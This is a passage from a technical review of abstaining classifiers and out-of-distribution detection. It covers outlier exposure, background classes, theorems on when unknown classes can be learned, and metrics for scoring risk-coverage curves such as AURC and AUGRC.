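In the blood test, the largest output is 0.64 at a reading of 90 and 0.50 at 45. A threshold on the largest output would reject the familiar but ambiguous patient at 45 before the unfamiliar one at 90. The K+1 output avoids this mistake. The problem shrinks with more classes. With 100, a clear outlier gets outputs near 0.01, far below the 0.5 for an input that is ambiguous between two classes.

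Bitterwolf and colleagues trained both kinds of network on CIFAR-10, with varied photographs from the OpenImages collection as outliers. The table shows the percentage of outside images each network accepts at a threshold that accepts 95% of CIFAR-10 images. The average covers seven kinds of outside images absent from training, including two kinds of artificial noise.

| Method | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | New OpenImages photographs | Average of seven |
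|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, softmax | 47.9 | 60.4 | 63.7 | 53.0 |
| Outlier exposure | 9.6 | 54.1 | 3.5 | 15.2 |
| Background class, K+1 output | 2.4 | 72.0 | 0.1 | 18.8 |
| Background class, largest class output | 7.5 | 55.2 | 1.7 | 16.5 |

Every method shows a large and similar gain on average, but much of it comes from easy cases. On CIFAR-100, whose images most resemble the known ones, the K+1 output did worse than an ordinary network. With CIFAR-100 as the known classes and CIFAR-10 outside, every method trained with these outliers did worse than the ordinary network, which accepted 80.6% of the outside images. The K+1 output accepted 93.9%, close to the 95% that a random score would accept. It had probably learned to distinguish OpenImages from CIFAR photographs, which helps little when the known and outside images both come from CIFAR. Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend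 the largest class output as the safest choice for unknown situations, because it also reflects the classifier's uncertainty.

### When the outliers are the wrong ones

The blood test shows how unsuitable training outliers bias a classifier. With α = 0.1 and evenly spread training outliers, the optimal rule outputs K+1 for readings below 3.2 or above 86.8. It withholds a diagnosis from only 0.4% of healthy and ill patients. It flags 58% of the real outside readings if they are also evenly spread, but practically none if they cluster around 45. If the training outliers cluster around 45 instead, the classifier outputs K+1 for readings between 43.2 and 46.8. It then withholds a diagnosis from 4.6% of healthy and ill patients, and it flags fewer than 2% of the real outside readings if those are evenly spread.

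Li and colleagues produced a similar failure with photographs by training a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the outlier class. The network recognised bottles and cans as outliers but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. Outlier exposure can also make a network too cautious. In another of their experiments, it reduced a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy by more than 10% on altered images of the known classes. A hospital that changes its scanner would want the classifier to keep recognising known diseases instead of labelling every new image as a new disease.

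Narasimhan and colleagues measured how much it matters whether the training outliers match the test outliers, using CIFAR-100 as the known classes and a risk that counted both kinds of failure. When the two sets of outliers came from different collections, one of their two methods that needed no outliers had the lowest risk in seven of ten comparisons. When both sets came from the same collection, their method trained with outliers had the lowest risk in five of seven, even though only 10% of the images in its unlabelled set were outliers, compared with 90% in the mismatched tests.

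An unlabeled set that mixes familiar and outside inputs can come from the inputs that a working classifier receives, so nobody has to guess what the real outside inputs look like. If 10% of the set is outside, its density divided by f_in(x) is 0.9 + 0.1 g(x), where g(x) is the density of outside inputs divided by f_in(x). A second classifier that separates the set from the training data can estimate the set's ratio. On inputs that are certainly familiar, g(x) is 0, so the estimate there gives the familiar share of the set, 0.9. Where the estimate is 1.4, g(x) is 5.

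*Conservative Prediction via Data-Driven Confidence Minimization* (Choi, Tajwar and colleagues, 2023) applies the outlier-exposure loss to a mixed set of this kind. The known images in the mixed set do little harm, because ordinary training raises the model's confidence on them again. With ten classes and the usual weight of 0.5 on this loss, a clear known image that is equally common in the training and mixed sets has an ideal output of 0.7 for its class, while an outside image has 0.1 for every class. Choi and colleagues proved that a threshold then separates the two groups, provided that the outside inputs at test time resemble those in the mixed set and lie apart from the known ones. Their method rejected more outside images than outlier exposure did, but the comparison favours it, because its mixed set came from the test distribution and the outlier set used for outlier exposure did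 not.

Outliers can be generated instead of collected. *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes several methods. VOS fits a distribution to each known class in the network's internal features and samples from its low-density regions, and another method mixes rotated copies of training images. *BootOOD* (2025) also builds artificial outliers from the features of known classes, on the grounds that external collections may miss the fine distinctions in a task and that making room for them can reduce accuracy. For text classification, *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) trains a language model on two known classes and a third class of synthetic outliers. The model's risk, averaged over coverage levels, was lower than that of thresholds on ordinary scores. As in the blood test example, artificial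 outliers help only if the real ones fall in the same region.

### Which methods do best?

In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) compared 22 confidence scores on networks trained on four small or medium-sized image collections. They grouped collections of outside images, which belong to none of the known classes, into near, middle and far by their distance from the training images in the features of CLIP, a model trained on captioned pictures. Softmax-based scores were best at detecting a network's mistakes on known classes, but other scores were usually better at detecting outside images. For convolutional networks, the raw class scores did best on near images, and measures of the internal features' geometry did best on far ones. For vision transformers, a newer type of network,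 the best scores often measured how badly a simplified version of the features reconstructed the original. Networks trained with the Deep Gamblers loss followed the same broad pattern as other convolutional networks.

These results fit the optimal rule, in which doubt and unfamiliarity are separate quantities. They don't test the sum of the two, because Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compared outside images only with known images that the network had classified correctly. The researchers also tried to predict which scores would work well for a new network from its internal geometry. The predicted shortlists worked well when both networks were convolutional, but for transformers and ImageNet models, random shortlists of the same size did about as well.

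In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) tested pairs of scores on inputs that included both known and outside images. Their classifiers answer only if one score passes a familiarity threshold and the other passes a confidence threshold. This approximates the optimal rule, but it can't reject an input that narrowly passes both tests, like the blood-test reading of 50. Using two scores instead of one clearly improved results on outside images far from the known classes, but only marginally on near ones. Part of the improvement is automatic, because the best result over two thresholds can't be worse than the best over one of them.

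A background class did far better in a test on photographs of apple leaves. Shah (2026), in *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, trained networks to recognise four leaf diseases and healthy leaves, using 1,600 unrelated photographs as outliers, and then tested the networks on flowers, cars and textures. Energy fine-tuning, one of the methods in the table, trains the network to produce raw class scores that are high overall for known images and low overall for outliers. The last column shows the share of flowers accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95% of leaves.

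| Method | Accuracy on leaves, averaged over classes | AUROC on flowers | Flowers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, softmax | 93.4% | 0.415 | 100% |
| Outlier exposure | 93.6% | 0.826 | 84.7% |
| Energy fine-tuning | 92.3% | 0.952 | 21.2% |
| Background class | 94.4% | 0.999 | 0.1% |

The ordinary network was worse than guessing, since it tended to be more confident about flowers than about leaves. Shah treats the background class as an upper bound and leaves it out of the ranking because that method trains on labelled outliers. But outlier exposure and energy fine-tuning trained on the same 1,600 photographs and also treated them all as outliers, so the exclusion is hard to justify. The background-class network started from different weights and trained with a different loss, which may explain part of its lead.

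Its success probably also reflects the task. Photographs of apple leaves look much alike, so varied outliers can teach a network to reject almost anything else. Keyboards and porcupines have much less in common, and Li and colleagues used only two classes of outliers. A grower would also need the classifier to reject leaves with a disease that was absent from its training data. Shah dropped the rarer classes from the dataset instead of using them as outside inputs, so the experiment did not test this.

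## Can unknown classes be recognised without examples of them?

Training with stand-in outliers works only to the extent that the outliers resemble real inputs from unknown classes. Fang and colleagues asked what a learner can achieve when it trains without outliers. They published their first results at a conference in 2022 and extended them in the 2024 paper.

The learner receives n labelled examples from the known classes and picks a classifier from a fixed family. It may face any pair of distributions on a given list, where each pair has one distribution for known-class inputs and one for outside inputs. Detection is learnable if, for every α from 0 to 1, the chosen classifier's α-risk approaches the lowest α-risk in the family as n grows, at a rate that holds for every pair on the list.

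Each pair consists of a known-class source and an outside source, and the training data come only from the known-class source. If two pairs share the same known-class source, the learner cannot tell them apart from its training data, so its classifier has to work for both outside sources.

### The linear condition

Fang and colleagues found a condition that any learnable problem must meet:

best α-risk = (1 − α) × best risk on known inputs + α × best risk on outside inputs

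Each "best" is the lowest value that classifiers in the family can approach. The left side is never smaller than the right, because each part on the right can use a different classifier. The two sides are equal only if a single classifier can come arbitrarily close to the best on both parts at once.

The condition is necessary because α only weights two numbers, the learner's risk on known inputs and its risk on outside inputs. The learner's average α-risk is therefore a straight line when plotted against α. If that line approaches the best α-risk at every α, the best α-risk must be a straight line too.

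The condition can fail even when every input has the same value. Suppose every known patient is ill and has a reading of 50, and every outside patient also has a reading of 50. Always answering "ill" gives a risk of 0 on known inputs, and always answering K+1 gives a risk of 0 on outside inputs, so the right side is 0 for every α. But "ill" has an α-risk of α and K+1 has an α-risk of 1 − α, so the best α-risk at α = 0.5 is 0.5. More data cannot help, because a learner that outputs K+1 with probability q exceeds the best risk by q at α = 0 and by 1 − q at α = 1, and at least one of these is 0.5 or more.

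By their first impossibility theorem, detection is not learnable if the list contains every pair of sources and the family of classifiers includes one that gives some input a known label and another that labels it K+1. The whole proof is this example, with both sources placed on that input.

The condition also fails in the blood test with evenly spread outside readings. At α = 0.1 the optimal rule has an α-risk of 0.105, while the right side of the condition is 0.9 × 0.067 = 0.060. This failure shows only that no classifier is close to the best at every α, so the optimal rule may still be useful to a hospital that has chosen α = 0.1.

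Ranking inputs by familiarity, without a threshold, has the same problem. Suppose the known classes produce two readings equally often, and the outside source always produces one of them. If the learner ranks one reading as less familiar than the other, the ranking's AUROC is 0.75 when the outside source produces the less familiar reading and 0.25 when it produces the more familiar one. The training data are the same in both cases.

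### Sources that never overlap

Keeping the two sources apart removes this obstacle but leaves another. Suppose each classifier in the family flags readings above some cut-off and accepts the rest. If known patients have a reading of 50 and outside patients have a reading of 10, every cut-off that accepts the known patients also accepts the outside ones. The best α-risk at α = 0.5 is again 0.5, although each part of the risk can reach 0 on its own. Classifiers that accept only the readings within an interval handle this case, but they fail when known patients have readings of 40 and 60 and outside patients have a reading of 50.

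The VC dimension of a family is, here, the largest number of inputs that the family can divide into accepted and flagged in every possible way. It is 1 for the cut-offs and 2 for the intervals. Fang and colleagues proved that every family with a finite VC dimension fails for some pair of disjoint sources, under two mild assumptions: each input is flagged by at least one classifier in the family, and there is no limit on how many inputs a classifier can accept.

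The proof starts with a set of inputs whose size exceeds the VC dimension by at least two. Some classifier in the family accepts them all. The Sauer–Shelah lemma, a counting result, shows that the family cannot produce every mixed division of this set. The proof picks a missing division and assumes that the known classes produce the inputs on one side and the outside source produces those on the other. The first classifier accepts all the known inputs, and for each outside input some classifier flags it. If detection were learnable, applying the linear condition to the outside inputs one at a time would require a single classifier that accepts every known input and flags every outside one. That classifier would produce the missing division, which the family cannot do.

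A finite VC dimension guarantees that ordinary classification can be learned, but it rules out learning to recognise unknown classes without examples of them. Common neural networks of a fixed size have a finite VC dimension.

### When learning is possible

Detection becomes learnable if the known and unknown classes share no inputs, only finitely many inputs are possible, and the family of classifiers can divide them in any way, except perhaps by flagging them all. With one known class, the learner can accept the inputs it saw in training and flag all others. It then never accepts an input from an unknown class, and on average it flags at most a share m/(en) of known inputs, where m is the number of possible inputs, n is the number of training examples, and e is about 2.718. With 1,000 possible inputs and 10,000 examples, this bound is 3.7%.

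Fang and colleagues proved that, for large enough fully connected networks, detection with disjoint sources is learnable exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible images of the size used in CIFAR-10, so the result is useless for any real training set.

With several known classes, their theorem uses a detector that accepts or flags each input and an ordinary classifier that labels the accepted ones. It assumes that outputting K+1 for a known input costs at least as much as confusing two known classes. The 0/1 loss meets this condition with equality, because both mistakes cost 1. Under Chow's rule the order is reversed, because abstaining is worthwhile only when it costs less than an error.

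Under the assumption, the detector doesn't have to account for doubt between the known classes. If K+1 has a loss of 0.2, it is the best output for a familiar patient who is equally likely to be healthy or ill. A perfect detector classifies this patient as familiar, so the patient receives a diagnosis with an expected loss of 0.5. The theorem therefore doesn't cover classifiers that use K+1 for both doubt and unfamiliarity, though it doesn't show that they are unlearnable.

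Detection can also be learnable when the list contains only finitely many known-class distributions, no matter how many outside sources are paired with each. If the inputs lie in a bounded region, detection is learnable in this case exactly when the family meets a compatibility condition. For each known-class distribution and every ε > 0, a single classifier must be within ε of the best risk on known inputs and within ε of the best risk on inputs from every outside source paired with that distribution. The linear condition allows a different classifier for each pair.

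With enough data, a learner can identify which distribution on a finite list applies and output a classifier prepared for it. The excess risk then shrinks almost as fast as n^(−1/2). If the list has only one pair, the learner in the proof does not use its training data. Fang and colleagues defend the finite list by arguing that researchers have only finitely many datasets, such as CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. This defence is weak for a hospital, because its patients may not match any distribution listed in advance.

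Another positive result requires an equal mixture of known and outside inputs to fill a bounded region fairly evenly, with a density between 1/b and b for some fixed b. The family of classifiers must also have limited complexity and contain a classifier that makes no errors. A learner can then choose, among the classifiers that fit the training data, the one that labels as much of the region as possible as outside. This works because outside inputs must occupy whatever space the known classes leave empty.

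### Letting the learner ask for more data

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, tried to explain why detection often works in practice despite discouraging theory. They pointed out that Fang and colleagues require uniform learnability, in which a number of examples fixed in advance must be enough for every pair on the list. Under non-uniform learnability, the learner may draw as many examples as the particular source requires. It must eventually stop, and its risk must then be within ε of the minimum with probability at least 1 − δ. Garov and Chaudhuri also let the learner choose any classifier, which removes the obstacle of a finite VC dimension.

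Even then, disjoint sources are not enough. Suppose known readings are spread evenly between 0 and 1 except for a tiny gap, and every outside reading falls at the midpoint of the gap. However many examples the learner draws before stopping, the gap can be so narrow that moving it would almost certainly leave those examples unchanged. If the learner accepts a share v of the range, its risk is about 1 − v on known inputs and, averaged over all positions of the gap, about v on outside inputs. At α = 0.5 the average α-risk is 0.5, no better than giving every input the same output. Yet for each position of the gap, some classifier makes no errors. Garov and Chaudhuri used a similar construction to prove a lower bound of α(1 − α), which is 0.25 at α = 0.5.

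Their construction also disproves the 2022 conference paper's conjecture that detection is learnable if the family has a finite VC dimension and, for each pair of sources, contains a classifier close to the best on both parts. In the example with the gap, the family of classifiers that flag a single reading and accept all others has a VC dimension of 1. It contains a perfect classifier for every position of the gap, but no learner can find it.

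The conjecture, as Garov and Chaudhuri quote it, is about one pair at a time, so its condition is weaker than compatibility. Adding compatibility would not make it true, because the family in this example also meets that condition. Each known-class distribution in the family has only one outside source, the midpoint of its gap.

Stronger assumptions about the sources give better results:

| Assumption | Learnable with no limit on examples | Learnable with a fixed number of examples |
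|---|---|---|
| Disjoint sources | No | No |
| Sources more than a known distance τ apart | Yes | Yes, if the known inputs also lie within a known diameter |
| Disjoint sources, and one of them has a density that changes no faster than a known rate | Yes | Yes, if the known inputs also lie within a known diameter |
| Disjoint sources, and the known inputs form a convex region | No, with two or more measurements | No, with two or more measurements |
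| As in the row above, and the known inputs have a density | Yes | No, with two or more measurements |

### The cautious learner

Most of the positive results use one procedure or a variation of it. The learner rules out the outside sources on the list that are inconsistent with the training examples, then accepts an input only if none of the remaining sources could have produced it. It never accepts an outside input, so its only errors are flagging known inputs. El-Yaniv and Wiener's classifier for noise-free problems is similarly cautious, answering only where all the classifiers that fit the data agree.

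When the sources are more than τ apart, the learner can accept everything within τ of a training example. Suppose known readings span at most 100 units and τ is 5. The paper divides the range into at most 40 cells of width 5 and shows that, with enough examples, at least one falls in every cell that holds a non-negligible share of known inputs. About 5,300 examples are enough for the learner to flag at most 5% of known inputs, with 95% probability. With ten measurements per patient and the same diameter, there may be 10²¹ cells, and the bound rises to about 10²⁴ examples. Real data may occupy far fewer cells, but the theory doesn't assume so.

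If the diameter is unknown, no fixed number of examples is enough. For any number N, the inputs could lie in 3N widely separated spots, with the known classes occupying 2N of them at random and the outside source occupying the rest. After N examples, the learner has seen at most N spots. If it flags all the others, it flags at least half of the known inputs, and if it accepts them, it accepts every outside input. At α = 0.5, its average risk is at least 0.25. A learner that can keep drawing examples can check what share of fresh known inputs it would flag and stop once that share is small.

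A limit on how fast a density changes has much the same effect as distance between known and outside inputs. If the outside density is zero at every known input and can rise only slowly, few outside inputs fall close to a known one, so accepting small regions around the training examples is fairly safe. If the limit applies to the known density instead, the learner can accept regions where its training examples are dense.

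A convex region contains the straight line between any two of its points, so the learner can accept everything that lies between training examples. With one measurement, it accepts the range from the lowest to the highest reading, and after n training examples, on average at most 2/(n + 1) of new known readings fall outside that range. With two measurements, nearly all the known inputs might lie on the edge of a disc. The training examples then form the corners of a polygon inside the disc, and almost every new input on the edge falls outside the polygon. If the known inputs have a density, they can't lie exactly on the edge, and the polygon eventually covers most of them. But for any fixed number of examples, the inputs can crowd so close to the edge that this number is too few.

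The blood test satisfies none of these assumptions, because both of its bell curves extend over all possible readings. Garov and Chaudhuri acknowledge that their results don't explain why detection succeeds in different applications. They suspect that judging a learner by its worst case is too harsh, and suggest studying average cases or giving the learner a batch of unlabelled test inputs.

### Abstaining with unlabelled test inputs

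Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, had already studied learners that receive such a batch. Their learner has n labelled training inputs from a distribution P and n unlabelled test inputs from a distribution Q. It must label each test input as one of two classes or abstain with loss c. An unknown rule f, from a known family of VC dimension d, determines all the correct labels without noise.

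The learner first trains a classifier h that makes no errors on the training data. It then chooses a probability aᵢ of abstaining on each test input xᵢ, so as to minimise

max over g of (1/n) Σ [aᵢ c + (1 − aᵢ) 1[g(xᵢ) ≠ h(xᵢ)]]

Here g ranges over all the rules in the family that fit the training data. Since f is one of them, the true loss cannot exceed this maximum. Every quantity in the formula is known, so the learner can minimise it without knowing P, Q or f.

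The penalty c for abstaining keeps the learner from abstaining too often. Suppose the family consists of the rules that label one reading "ill" and all others "healthy", and the learner has seen 1,000 healthy examples. Any new reading could be the exception, so a learner that answers only where all fitting rules agree would abstain on every new reading. But calling all 1,000 distinct test readings healthy produces at most one error, a loss of at most 0.001. Abstaining on all of them would give a loss of c, so Kalai and Kanade's learner answers.

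They proved that

expected loss ≤ c × TV(P, Q) + 2d log₂(3n)/n

TV(P, Q) is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between P and Q over all inputs. It is 0 when the distributions are the same and 1 when they have no inputs in common. The first term is therefore the risk that would come from abstaining on the part of Q that P doesn't cover. The second is the usual risk from learning f from only n examples, and would remain even if P and Q were the same. If 10% of test inputs come from a region absent from training and the rest follow P, then TV(P, Q) = 0.1. With c = 0.2, d = 10 and n = 10,000, the bound is 0.02 + 0.03 = 0.05.

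The bound holds because a learner that knew both distributions could answer where P covers Q and abstain elsewhere, and the minimisation yields a strategy at least as good in the worst case.

The first term is too large when test inputs resemble those in training but come in different proportions. Suppose half the patients in training are ill but only a fifth of those in a clinic, and the readings of healthy and ill patients don't overlap. TV(P, Q) is then 0.3, and with the same c, d and n the bound is 0.09. Kalai and Kanade also give a version of the bound for any k ≥ 1, in which the first term counts only the excess of Q over k times P, and the second term is k times as large. No reading is more than 1.6 times as common in the clinic as in training, so setting k = 1.6 removes the first term and lowers the bound to about 0.05.

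The learner can also handle a new input that arrives after the batch by substituting it for one of the test inputs and repeating the calculation. The expected loss has the same bound. The calculation requires finding the rule with the fewest training errors, which is NP-hard even for many simple families of rules. One can use a neural network instead, but the guarantee no longer applies.

The theorem covers unfamiliar inputs, but it assumes that each belongs to one of the two known classes. A patient with a third disease has no correct label in this model. Suppose the rules in the family are cut-offs, the training data place the true cut-off between 43 and 47, and this patient has a reading of 150. Every rule that fits the data labels that reading "ill", so abstaining would only add to the worst-case loss. The learner therefore diagnoses the patient as ill, even if no one in the training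 data had a reading near 150.

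## How should an abstaining classifier be scored?

If we know the abstention cost c, we can score a classifier by its abstention-cost risk on labelled test data. To be worth using, the classifier should have a risk lower than c, which is the risk of always abstaining, and lower than its own error rate when it always answers. We can use the α-risk in the same way, but the test data must also include inputs from outside the known classes.

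Researchers who develop methods for general use have no particular c in mind, because the right value for a hospital is very different from the right value for a spam filter. They therefore test the classifier at every coverage.

### The risk-coverage curve

To draw a risk-coverage curve, one sorts the test inputs by confidence, lets the classifier answer only the k inputs with the highest confidence, and computes the selective risk for each k. The table shows this calculation for ten inputs.

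| k | Confidence | Answer | Coverage | Selective risk | Errors, as share of all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | right | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.97 | right | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 0.95 | wrong | 30% | 33.3% | 10% |
| 4 | 0.93 | right | 40% | 25.0% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.90 | right | 50% | 20.0% | 10% |
| 6 | 0.86 | right | 60% | 16.7% | 10% |
| 7 | 0.81 | wrong | 70% | 28.6% | 20% |
| 8 | 0.74 | right | 80% | 25.0% | 20% |
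| 9 | 0.65 | right | 90% | 22.2% | 20% |
| 10 | 0.55 | wrong | 100% | 30.0% | 30% |

The selective risk goes up and down because each correct answer lowers the proportion of errors so far. The last column never falls. Traub, Bungert and colleagues call it the generalised risk in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024). It equals coverage times selective risk, and is the error rate E that Chow plotted against the abstention rate in 1970.

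The best threshold gives the coverage at which the generalised curve has slope c, because one more answer there adds as much risk as the abstention it replaces. In the example with evenly spread posteriors, the generalised risk at coverage v is v²/4. Its slope is v/2, which equals 0.2 at 40% coverage, the same coverage as under Chow's rule. The selective risk in that example is v/4, which has slope 1/4 everywhere and so doesn't help in choosing a threshold.

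In the table, seven inputs have a confidence of at least 0.8. Answering those seven at c = 0.2 gives a risk of 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.26, which is worse than always abstaining. Answering only the first two gives 0.16, but picking the threshold on the test data makes any classifier look better than it is.

### Areas under the curve

Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018) summarised the risk-coverage curve by the area under it, the AURC. On test data, this is the average of the selective-risk column, 0.201 in the table. Traub and colleagues named the area under the generalised curve the AUGRC. It is the average of the last column, 0.130. Lower is better for both. With evenly spread posteriors, the AURC is ∫₀¹ v/4 dv = 1/8 and the AUGRC is ∫₀¹ v²/4 dv = 1/12.

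A classifier that makes many errors has a large area however well it ranks them. The excess AURC, or E-AURC, therefore subtracts the area for an ideal ranking, in which every error comes after every correct answer. Moving the three errors in the table to the bottom gives an area of 0.065, so the excess is 0.136. For a large test set with error rate r, the ideal area is

r + (1 − r) ln(1 − r)

Only someone who knew the labels could produce this ranking. With evenly spread posteriors, the ideal area is 0.034. A classifier that uses the exact posteriors still has an excess of 0.091, even though no score computed from the input could give a better ranking.

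The excess still depends on accuracy. A random ranking has a selective risk of r at every coverage, so its excess is −(1 − r) ln(1 − r), which is 0.049 at an error rate of 5% and 0.250 at 30%. Cattelan and Silva (2023) divide the excess by this amount, so an ideal ranking scores 0 and a random ranking scores 1. On this scale, the exact posteriors score 0.42. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), which tests abstention in identifying molecules from mass spectra, also uses random rejection as its baseline and reports a relative AURC.

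### The case against AURC

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, recommended AURC as the main score for any method that detects a classifier's errors. They wanted one number to cover both accuracy and ranking, because some methods change how the classifier trains. Such a method could make the classifier worse by adding errors that are easy to detect, which would improve a score based only on ranking. Three of the four researchers later joined Traub in arguing against AURC.

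Their objection is to how much each error counts. Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2025) proved in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* that AURC averages the loss over inputs, weighting each by −ln u, where u is the share of inputs with higher confidence. AUGRC weights each input by 1 − u. On a test set of 10,000 inputs, an error on the highest-confidence input counts about 14 times as much as one in the middle of the ranking under AURC, and twice as much under AUGRC.

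Traub and colleagues want a score that improves whenever accuracy or ranking quality improves and the other stays the same. They measure ranking quality by the failure AUROC, the probability that a random correct answer has a higher confidence than a random error. AUGRC meets the requirement because

AUGRC = acc (1 − acc)(1 − AUROC) + (1 − acc)²/2

where acc is the accuracy at full coverage. The formula is the probability that, of two random test inputs, the first is misclassified and has the higher confidence.

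AURC does not meet it. Traub and colleagues show this with three rankings of 20 predictions, one of which has a better AURC than another despite a lower accuracy and a lower AUROC. The same happens with these two classifiers, each tested on 20 inputs:

| | Ranks of the errors | Accuracy | AUROC | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 1, 18, 19, 20 | 80% | 0.750 | 0.195 | 0.065 |
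| Classifier B | 12, 13, 14, 15, 17 | 75% | 0.747 | 0.103 | 0.085 |

A's AURC is almost twice B's, and nearly all of it comes from the single error at rank 1.

Whether this is a flaw depends on c. B can answer 11 inputs without an error, for a risk of 0.45c. A does best by answering 17 inputs with one error, for a risk of 0.05 + 0.15c, or by abstaining on everything if c is very small. B is therefore better when c is below 1/6, and A is better when c is above it. For a hospital that considers an error ten times as bad as an abstention (c = 0.1), AURC ranks the two correctly and AUGRC does not. The failure AUROC gives every pair of an error and a correct answer the same weight, so anyone who measures ranking quality with it has already decided not to give extra weight to the top of the ranking.

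On CIFAR-10, Traub and colleagues compared the Deep Gamblers reserve with an entropy score from Monte Carlo dropout, which runs a network many times with random units switched off. The Deep Gamblers model had higher accuracy, and its reserve had a better AUROC but a worse AURC. The AURC was worse because of a handful of confident errors, four of them in the first 27% of coverage, out of 446 errors. The images behind these errors were ambiguous or had wrong labels. A few bad labels can therefore decide a comparison by AURC, which is a good reason to distrust it on benchmarks where nobody has checked the labels.

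Traub and colleagues ranked 13 confidence scores on six datasets, averaging the ranks over 500 random resamples of each test set. Switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three on five of the six datasets. The change is smaller on the original test sets, where the same three scores lead under both measures on three of the six. The Deep Gamblers reserve rose from eighth place to third on CIFAR-10, one of the biggest moves.

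AUGRC adds little when the scores being compared come from the same classifier, because accuracy is then fixed and AUGRC is a decreasing function of AUROC. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026), a study of abstention on rare diseases, found that this formula held to within 0.00001 on its own data and concluded that AUGRC could not serve as an independent check. It instead reports AUROC with the result at a chosen operating point. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) reports both areas.

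### Ties, endpoints and small samples

Two programs can compute different AURCs from the same predictions. Jaeger and colleagues found two faults in published code that matter when many inputs share a confidence, which often happens at exactly 0 or 1. One program treated tied inputs as if they had an order. If the first three inputs in the ten-input table all had a confidence of 1, the AURC would range from 0.201 to 0.351 depending on where the error fell among them. The other program had no proper endpoint for the curve, so the risk dropped to zero below the lowest coverage that a threshold could reach. In the same example, this would set the first 30% of the curve to zero and lower the area to about 0.167. This fault favours methods that give many inputs the same top confidence.

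Jaeger and colleagues fixed both faults by adding a point to the curve only where the confidence changes and by extending the last risk down to zero coverage. For ties, *ShiftGuard* (2026) uses the expected risk under a random order, which gives 0.267 here.

The area also depends on the range of coverage. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026) tried to reproduce a published comparison that did not state its range. The original reported an area of 0.068 for a perfect ranking at 63% accuracy. The formula for the ideal area gives 0.079 over the full range and about 0.01 if the curve stops at 73.7% coverage, as another figure in the original suggests. In cross-validation, one can average the areas of the folds or pool all the predictions into one curve. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) notes that the results can differ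 appreciably, because each fold has its own confidence scale.

Even a correct program only estimates the area for the whole population. With evenly spread posteriors and 1,000 test inputs, the standard error of the AURC is about 0.011, or 9% of its value. Zhou and colleagues studied the usual estimate, which gives the input with the r-th lowest confidence a weight of

1/n + 1/(n−1) + … + 1/(n−r+1)

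They also derived a slightly lower alternative, −ln(1 − r/(n+1)). Both are biased in small samples because an input's rank in the sample only approximates its rank in the population. The weights tend to be too low for the most confident inputs and too high for the rest. The error of both estimates shrinks in proportion to √(ln n/n), so a hundred times as much data reduces it about sevenfold.

Zhou and colleagues tested the estimates by splitting test sets of images and product reviews into batches of 8 to 1,024. Both estimates approached the value for the full test set as the batches grew. The SELE score, which Franc, Prusa and Voracek proposed as an easier-to-minimise substitute for AURC, stayed well below that value. Zhou and colleagues argue that no substitute is necessary, since a network can train on the AURC estimate itself. Doing so lowered one network's AURC by 10% on CIFAR-10 and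 2% on CIFAR-100, compared with fine-tuning on cross-entropy. Training on SELE lowered it by 10% and 1%, so SELE's bias as an estimate did little harm in training.

### What one number hides

Two classifiers can have nearly the same AUGRC but differ in accuracy and failure AUROC. A classifier with 90% accuracy and a failure AUROC of 0.80 has an AUGRC of 0.023, while one with 85% accuracy and a failure AUROC of 0.90 has an AUGRC of 0.024. The first is better for a user who seldom abstains, because it is more accurate when it answers every input.

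In practice, accuracy and ranking quality can favour different methods. Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025), in *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, compared sixteen confidence scores over 30 months of Android apps. They updated the classifiers each month with labels for 50 to 400 apps. At every labelling budget, the method with the best F1 score, which combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct, differed from the one with the lowest E-AURC. For most classifiers, abstaining lowered the F1 score on the apps they still classified.

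Both areas also average over coverages that few users would choose. In the blood test, Chow's rule classifies half of all patients when c is about 0.011. The lower half of the coverage range therefore matters only to someone who considers an error at least 90 times as bad as an abstention. Traub and colleagues suggest computing the area over part of the range when the rest is known to be irrelevant.

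When two curves cross, the one with the better area may be the worse choice for a given user. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) warns that a method can lead at coverages of 50–70%, and so have a good area, but do worse at 80%, as happened in one of its experiments. When a method has two thresholds, many pairs of them give the same coverage, so one pair must be chosen. Li and colleagues, who tested pairs of scores on known and outside images, compute their DS-AURC from the thresholds with the lowest risk on the test data at each coverage, and describe the result as an optimistic bound.

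With the 0/1 loss, the areas also count every error equally. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a test for language models, gives each question its own penalty L for an error. A correct answer earns 1 and an unnecessary abstention loses 2, so the model should answer when its probability of being right is at least (L − 2)/(L + 1). That threshold is 0.5 for L = 5 and 0.9 for L = 29. This is Chow's rule with a different c for each input. UtilityAUC is the area under the curve of average utility as the model answers more questions, rescaled so that the worst result is 0 and the best is 1. It can distinguish two systems that make errors at the same ranks if one system's errors are more serious.

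### Groups that gain less from abstention

An average can also improve while some people get worse answers. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) studies five datasets in which networks tend to learn a misleading shortcut. In one, the task is to find fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest tube, so a network may learn to look for tubes and other devices. It then does poorly on patients with fluid but no device, who are the most likely to need treatment.

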